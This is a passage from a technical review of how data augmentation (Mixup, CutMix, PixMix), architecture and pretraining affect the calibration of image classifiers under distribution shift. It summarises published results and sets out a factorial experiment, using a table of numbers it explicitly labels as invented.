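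3. Fit a temperature for each network on the second part, and look at its value. If it is above 1, use it. It lowers confidence, which is usually what shifted images need as well.
4. If the temperature is below 1, decide by the expected use. For images that will nearly all resemble the training data, apply it. If shifts are common or overconfident mistakes are costly, leave the network uncorrected, or retrain with a smaller α or with RegMixup and return to step 3.
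5. If a single temperature seems too crude, consider a correction that varies by image. TrustMix needs only clean images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) lists other methods that fit a temperature for each image using altered validation images or data from other known sources. The alterations must differ from the corruptions in the final test, or the test will be too easy.
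6. Write down the chosen network, its α and its correction. Only then run the shifted test sets, once, and report the results with and without the correction. If they lead to a different choice, that choice needs a new test set.

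## Comparing mixing with architecture and pretraining

To improve calibration on shifted images, one can change the augmentation, switch to a newer architecture, or start from weights pretrained on a larger dataset. Studies report sizeable calibration differences for all three, but ranking them is hard because newer architectures usually come with newer training recipes, which often include Mixup or CutMix.

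### Differences between architectures

The main early comparison dates from 2021. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and its shifted versions. These are the families they discuss most:

| Family | Network | Pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | vision transformer | large labelled datasets |
| MLP-Mixer | fully connected layers only | large labelled datasets |
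| BiT | ResNet | large labelled datasets |
| ResNeXt-WSL | ResNeXt | social media images with hashtags |
| SimCLR | ResNet | images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or ViT | images with accompanying text |
| AlexNet | early convolutional network | none |

On clean ImageNet, the ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT models were accurate and well calibrated. After temperature scaling, ViT models had a lower ECE than BiT models of the same accuracy, and changing the BiT model's size did not close the gap. On ImageNet-C, calibration worsened more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families.

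They summarized each family with a fitted curve,

$$\text{ECE} = a\,e^{k}$$

where $e$ is the classification error on a corrupted set. For ViT, $a$ is 0.09 and $k$ is 0.98. For BiT, they are 0.23 and 1.31. The curves give these values after temperature scaling:

| Classification error on ImageNet-C | ECE, BiT | ECE, ViT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 14.4% | 6.3% |

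On heavily corrupted images, a ViT has about half the calibration error of a BiT network with the same accuracy. PixMix reduced a ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-C by a similar factor, from 12.0% to 6.3%, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The PixMix figures are RMS errors without temperature scaling, and they include the benefit of higher accuracy, whereas the ViT and BiT networks are compared at equal accuracy.

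Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, because neither model size nor the amount of pretraining could fully explain the differences between model families. But the families also differed in training recipe, and the convolutional networks were mostly ResNets and close variants.

The transformers' calibration advantage disappears when they are compared with a newer convolutional network. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, with DeiT3-B, a ViT with an improved training recipe. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as ordinary ImageNet, and both had an accuracy of 85.5%. ConvNeXt was better calibrated on clean images and about as well calibrated on ImageNet-R. It also had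 the lower ECE in most comparisons at other model sizes.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared 13 models from two convolutional families (BiT and ConvNeXt) and two transformer families (ViT and Swin). On clean images, the most accurate convolutional network was better calibrated than the most accurate transformer, but no model was best in every experiment once they included shifted images. The 2021 advantage of ViT over ResNets is real, but transformers do not have that advantage over convolutional networks in general.

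Changing the architecture or pretraining often changes accuracy more than calibration, and accuracy may matter more. Minderer and colleagues imagined a user who pays for each wrong answer and pays less for each image the model passes to a person. They compared a large BiT network with a small one whose classification error was 8 points higher but whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. The large network cost the user less as long as no more than 70% of the images went to a person, though the small one would rank higher in a table that showed only ECE.

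### Two findings about pretraining

Minderer and colleagues found that the size of the pretraining dataset had no consistent effect on calibration. They compared BiT networks with three different pretraining sets and fine-tuned each on ImageNet. These are the ECE values on clean images after temperature scaling:

| Pretraining images | BiT-R50x1 | BiT-R101x3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
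| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

More data made the networks more accurate, but ECE hardly changed for the smaller network and rose and then fell for the larger one. Longer pretraining, with everything else fixed, raised accuracy but made calibration slightly worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining greatly improves calibration. They tested eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides from a different hospital and wildlife photographs from different places. For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five *foundation models*, which are large networks pretrained for general use, such as CLIP and DINOv2. They used five training losses and ran each combination once, which gave 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

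The fine-tuned models were better calibrated on both clean and shifted images, regardless of the correction applied after training. Roschewitz and colleagues plot this advantage but do not report its average size. Larger networks do not fully explain it, since a ViT-B that started from DINOv2 weights was better calibrated than a ViT-B trained from scratch. Among the models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size.

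Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Even the BiT network with the least pretraining was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images before its final training on the same dataset, so it had plenty of data for its task. The networks that Roschewitz and colleagues trained from scratch had far less, for example 35,126 retinal photographs in one task and 272,192 tissue images in another. Starting from a foundation model instead of from scratch may help a lot on a small task, even if increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images helps little on ImageNet.

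The test images also differ. The table gives ECE on clean images, where these networks have little calibration error left to remove, while Minderer and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration improve together on shifted images. If extra pretraining lowered a BiT network's classification error on a corrupted set from 60% to 50%, and the network stayed on its family's curve, its ECE would fall from 11.8% to 9.3%, even if its ECE on clean images did not change.

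The kind of pretraining may also matter. The BiT experiment changed the amount of labelled data but kept the method the same, whereas the foundation models were pretrained in several different ways. Results also differ between CLIP models. Minderer and colleagues found OpenAI's CLIP models well calibrated for their accuracy, but Vishniakov and colleagues found CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, overconfident on both clean ImageNet and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R, the OpenCLIP models had a higher ECE than the supervised models despite being more accurate.

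### Newer networks are underconfident on clean images

The networks in the 2021 comparison were mostly slightly overconfident on clean images. Several newer ones err in the other direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six public networks on ImageNet, on 95 corrupted versions of it, on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-A:

| Network | Pretraining before ImageNet | Group |
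| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | none | older |
| Swin-S3-B | none | older |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | older |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | newer |
| BEiT-B/16 | ImageNet-22k | newer |
| EVA-S/14 | ImageNet-22k | newer |

ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for the same dataset. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

On clean images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and 9.4% ECE, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the ViT. The newer networks were underconfident and the older ones overconfident.

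As corruption grew stronger, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, it rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. As with Mixup, the shift towards overconfidence at first cancels the newer networks' underconfidence, so their falling ECE doesn't mean that their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better.

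Temperature scaling had the same drawback as with an underconfident Mixup network. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-C by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. On ImageNet-V2, it improved ConvNeXt's calibration but worsened EVA's, and on ImageNet-A it worsened both.

The newer networks seem to have an advantage beyond low confidence. After temperature scaling on clean images, they still had a lower ECE than the older networks under severe shift. The scaling should have removed their advantage if it were only an offset in confidence.

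Choosing an architecture by its calibration on clean images is risky whenever some of the candidates are underconfident. Among the uncorrected networks of Hekler and colleagues, the ViT was better calibrated than ConvNeXt on clean images, but ConvNeXt's calibration held up better under shift. This limits a 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that the architectures with the best calibration on clean images were also the best calibrated on shifted ones.

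### The training recipe as another explanation

A network's training recipe includes its augmentation, the softness of its labels, its optimizer and the length of its training. If a new architecture comes with a new recipe, a comparison with an old ResNet reflects both changes. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the possible causes of the underconfidence, which could come from architecture, pretraining data or augmentation and regularization.

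Soft labels alone can make a network underconfident on clean images and give it a lower ECE on more corrupted ones. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues saw this pattern in one model family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident on clean images and was the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. To test the connection, they trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Without temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

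This matters for Mixup and CutMix, which also soften labels. If a modern network looks well calibrated on ImageNet-C, part of the reason may be the same offset that Mixup gives a ResNet.

Two results for ViT-B/16 suggest that the training recipe can even turn overconfidence into underconfidence. The ViT-B/16 that Hekler and colleagues tested was in their overconfident group. DeiT3-B has the same architecture and was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Vishniakov and colleagues found it slightly underconfident. Neither architecture nor the choice of pretraining dataset can explain this difference. However, the DeiT3 recipe changes several things at once, so the comparison does not show that label mixing is responsible.

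The medical experiments in *Beyond Overconfidence* support the same conclusion. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks on four medical datasets and tested the skin-image networks on 15 corruptions. This time ECE rose with classification error for all of these networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The architectures and pretrained weights were of the same kinds as before, but the unusual behaviour disappeared. They conclude that it stems from training rather than architecture. This is good evidence against a purely architectural explanation, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative because the images also changed.

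The published recipes confirm that the confound is common, though they don't settle it for every network:

- **DeiT and DeiT III.** Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, cite both as recipes that use CutMix.
- **ConvNeXt.** Pinto and colleagues describe its training recipe as very close to those of transformers.
- **The newer group as a whole.** Hekler and colleagues cite CutMix among the regularization techniques of this generation, but they do not list the settings behind each of their six networks.
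- **ResNets in public libraries.** Because of the newer torchvision recipe, even a "plain" ResNet may have learned from mixed labels.

Anyone comparing downloaded networks should check the augmentation and label smoothing used in each training stage, because a network may have been trained on blended images during pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither. If the model card doesn't list these settings, a fitted temperature well below 1 may indicate mixing or label smoothing.

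### The same augmentation on ResNet and DeiT

Nauen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they trained both architectures from scratch with the same set of augmentations. They used two ResNets and two sizes of DeiT on CIFAR-100, on TinyImageNet and on 200 classes of ImageNet. All their figures are for clean test images. These are the ECE values for the larger network of each type:

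| Training | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, DeiT-S | ImageNet-200, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-200, DeiT-S | TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet, DeiT-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mixing | 8.20% | 19.07% | 4.39% | 11.19% | 15.46% | 30.36% |
| Mixup | 6.03% | 6.36% | 17.58% | 6.02% | 5.99% | 5.42% |
| CutMix | 11.08% | 8.92% | 11.84% | 11.06% | 5.26% | 5.98% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 6.46% | 7.33% | 17.99% | 7.16% | 3.44% | 5.31% |

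Without mixing, the ResNet-50 is much better calibrated than the DeiT-S on all three datasets. With Mixup, the DeiT-S is far better calibrated on ImageNet-200, and the two are nearly equal on the others. Averaged over all three datasets and both model sizes, Mixup raises the ResNets' ECE from 9.3% to 12.2% and lowers the DeiTs' from 14.8% to 6.0%, so which architecture is better calibrated on average depends on whether they are trained with Mixup.

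Whether each network was overconfident or underconfident probably explains this. On ImageNet-200, the ResNet-50 with Mixup misclassifies 12.3% of the images, so overconfidence can account for at most 12.3 points of its 17.6% ECE, and at least 5.3 points must come from underconfidence. Mixup lowered the confidence of a network that had little overconfidence before. The DeiT-S trained without mixing had an accuracy of only 74.6% on the same images and was probably quite overconfident, so lowering its confidence could reduce its ECE more.

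This comparison has limits. All the networks were also trained with RandAugment, a set of random distortions, so "no mixing" is not the plain baseline of earlier sections. The DeiTs used a different optimizer and, on CIFAR-100, much larger versions of the images. The tables don't show how much results varied between training runs. A ResNet that is underconfident on clean images might be better calibrated than its baseline on corrupted ones, but nobody tested this here.

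The paper's main subject is a correction to CutMix's area-based labels. Nauen and colleagues located the object in every training image with a segmentation model and found that the area-based weight differs from the object-based one by 21.5 points on average. In 17% of blends, one of the two objects is not visible at all but still gets part of the label. OA-CutMix keeps the blended image and sets the weight to

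$$\lambda = \frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the visible object pixels from each image. If 6,000 pixels of a cat remain visible and the pasted patch shows 2,000 pixels of a truck, the label is 75% cat. If the patch shows only sky, the label is 100% cat.

With these labels, average ECE was 4.3% for the ResNets and 3.3% for the DeiTs, compared with 9.1% and 8.8% with ordinary CutMix. Unlike Mixup, this change helped both architectures by about the same amount. Nauen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more accurate labels. But the new weights are also more often close to 0 or 1, which makes the labels less soft and could by itself reduce underconfidence. If it does, part of the benefit might disappear on shifted images, where lower confidence is useful.

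### Augmentation on pretrained networks

Mixing could matter less for a network that starts from pretrained weights. Experiments on skin images give a little evidence about this. May, Caton and Dondio (2026), in *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, fine-tuned two EfficientNets with ImageNet pretraining and applied each augmentation to a random part of the training images. They tested on clean images only:

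| Augmentation | ECE, EfficientNet-B0 | ECE, EfficientNet-B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.00% | 2.07% |
| CutMix | 2.63% | 1.79% |
| Mixup | 2.54% | 1.98% |
| RandAugment | 2.05% | 1.79% |
| TrivialAugment | 1.79% | 1.68% |

TrivialAugment applies one random distortion to an image and, like RandAugment, keeps its label. Every augmentation lowered ECE for both networks, and the two label-preserving ones did at least as well as Mixup and CutMix. Switching from B0 to the larger B2 without augmentation helped about as much as adding RandAugment to B0. B2 gained at most 0.4 points from augmentation, so the two improvements are not additive.

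The B2 differences are too small to rank the methods. The test set has about 3,300 images, so even at 98% accuracy, the standard error of accuracy alone would be 0.24 points. The dataset has about 55 benign images for every melanoma, so even a program that always answers "benign" could have an ECE near zero. The study also reports how well the scores separate the two classes, and augmentation hardly changed this.

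*Studying the Impact of Augmentations on Medical Confidence Calibration* (May et al., 2023), an earlier comparison on several types of medical image, reported that Mixup, CutMix and Cutout also improved the calibration of ResNets but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

All of the melanoma networks were pretrained, so the study can't show whether pretraining changes the effect of mixing. Nauen and colleagues trained networks both from scratch and from pretrained checkpoints, but they report only accuracy for fine-tuning. Mixup did better than CutMix in fine-tuning, whereas CutMix did better on average when they trained DeiT from scratch. They suggest that the public checkpoints may already have been pretrained with Mixup. Some of the fine-tuning results look unreliable, such as those for a ResNet-50 that got only 9.4% of a set of bird photographs right without mixing, compared with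 83.0% with Mixup.

Roschewitz and colleagues came closest to testing soft labels and pretraining together. They trained networks from scratch and fine-tuned foundation models, using several losses for each. One loss combined label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions. For networks trained from scratch, it halved ECE on two of the eight tasks and gave the lowest uncorrected ECE on seven. For fine-tuned foundation models, it was still the best under shift on six of the eight, but it often worsened calibration on clean images. After a correction such as temperature scaling, no loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Mixup would probably behave similarly, although it also changes the images, which label smoothing does not.

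The ImageNet-R results of Bouniot and colleagues are the best available for comparing architecture with mixing under shift. The baseline ViT's ECE was 11 points higher than the baseline ResNet's, a larger difference than Mixup made for either network. The ResNet's better calibration is contrary to the 2021 findings.

None of these experiments varies augmentation, architecture and pretraining together while measuring calibration under shift, so the ranking of the three is unsettled. Pretraining has the best support for small tasks, because Roschewitz and colleagues found an advantage on real shifts and checked that model size did not explain it. The training recipe remains a serious alternative explanation for the apparent effect of architecture.

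### A controlled comparison

An experiment that could settle the question needs two architectures, two starting points and five augmentations, which makes 20 combinations, or *cells*. Five training runs per cell make 100 runs. It could work as follows:

1. Choose two architectures of similar cost, for example a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S/16.
2. Pretrain both on the same images, without label mixing or label smoothing. A downloaded checkpoint may already contain the augmentation under test. Keep the final test images out of the pretraining set.
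3. Train each architecture from random weights and from its pretrained weights, with the baseline, Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix.
4. Tune learning rate, weight decay and training length in every cell with the same number of trials, using clean held-out images. Mixup needs longer training and weaker weight decay than the baseline, so one fixed setting would favour some cells.
5. Test every run on the same clean, corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images, with and without temperature scaling. Save accuracy, ECE and the signed confidence gap.

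Five fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint share any peculiarity of that checkpoint. If the budget allows, it is better to pretrain each architecture two or three times and divide the fine-tuning runs among the resulting checkpoints.

Suppose the experiment gave these average ECE values on corrupted images. The numbers are invented:

| Architecture and start | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix | PixMix | Average |
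| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, random | 16 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 11.2 |
| ResNet, pretrained | 12 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 9.0 |
| ViT, random | 18 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 11.6 |
| ViT, pretrained | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Average | 13.5 | 9.0 | 11.25 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 9.75 |

Changing only the architecture, from the first cell of the first row to the first cell of the third, makes ECE 2 points worse. However, a study that compared only a plain ResNet with a pretrained ViT trained with Mixup would find ECEs of 16 and 9 and might attribute the 7-point improvement to the architecture.

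The *main effect* of a factor is its average effect over all settings of the others. For architecture, it is the ViT average minus the ResNet average, $9.4 - 10.1 = -0.7$. For pretraining, it is $8.1 - 11.4 = -3.3$. For the augmentations, measured against the baseline column, the effects are −4.5 for Mixup, −2.25 for CutMix, −5 for AugMix and −7 for PixMix. In this invented case, PixMix would help most on average and changing the architecture would help least.

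An *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on another. To find the interaction of Mixup and pretraining, average over the two architectures and compute Mixup's effect for each starting point:

$$\text{random start: } 9.5 - 17 = -7.5, \qquad \text{pretrained: } 8.5 - 10 = -1.5$$

The interaction is the difference, $-1.5 - (-7.5) = +6$. On average, pretraining removes 6 of the 7.5 points of improvement from Mixup, but the change is much larger for the ViT than for the ResNet. With pretraining, Mixup's effect changes from −6 to −4 for the ResNet and from −9 to +1 for the ViT. The main effect of −4.5 would therefore be a poor guide for a pretrained ViT, whose calibration Mixup makes slightly worse.

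The number of runs limits which of these effects the experiment can detect. If ECE varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs per cell give these standard errors:

| Effect | Runs in each average | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, or architecture | 50 | 0.20 |
| Mixup against baseline | 20 | 0.32 |
| Mixup with pretraining | 10 | 0.63 |
| Mixup with pretraining, difference between architectures | 5 | 1.26 |

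This comparison could detect an architecture effect of 0.7 points, but not a 2-point difference in how the two architectures respond to Mixup and pretraining together.

The same analysis should also use the signed confidence gap, because ECE can show an interaction even when Mixup's effect on confidence is constant. Suppose Mixup lowers confidence by 10 points in every cell. A network that was overconfident by 17 points is then overconfident by 7, and one that was overconfident by 4 is underconfident by 6. If the gap is the only source of error, ECE falls by 10 points in the first case and rises by 2 in the second, although the signed gap changes by −10 in both. An interaction that appears in ECE but not in the signed gap therefore means that Mixup changed both networks' confidence by the same amount, and that ECE responded differently because the networks had different confidence gaps to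 begin with.

If 100 runs on full ImageNet would take too much compute, the experiment could use the 200-class subset from Nauen and colleagues, which has about 259,000 training images, a fifth of the full set. Dropping CutMix and AugMix leaves 12 cells and still allows a comparison between a label-mixing method (Mixup) and a label-preserving one (PixMix). Dropping the pretrained cells would save more compute but leave out the starting point that most people now use.
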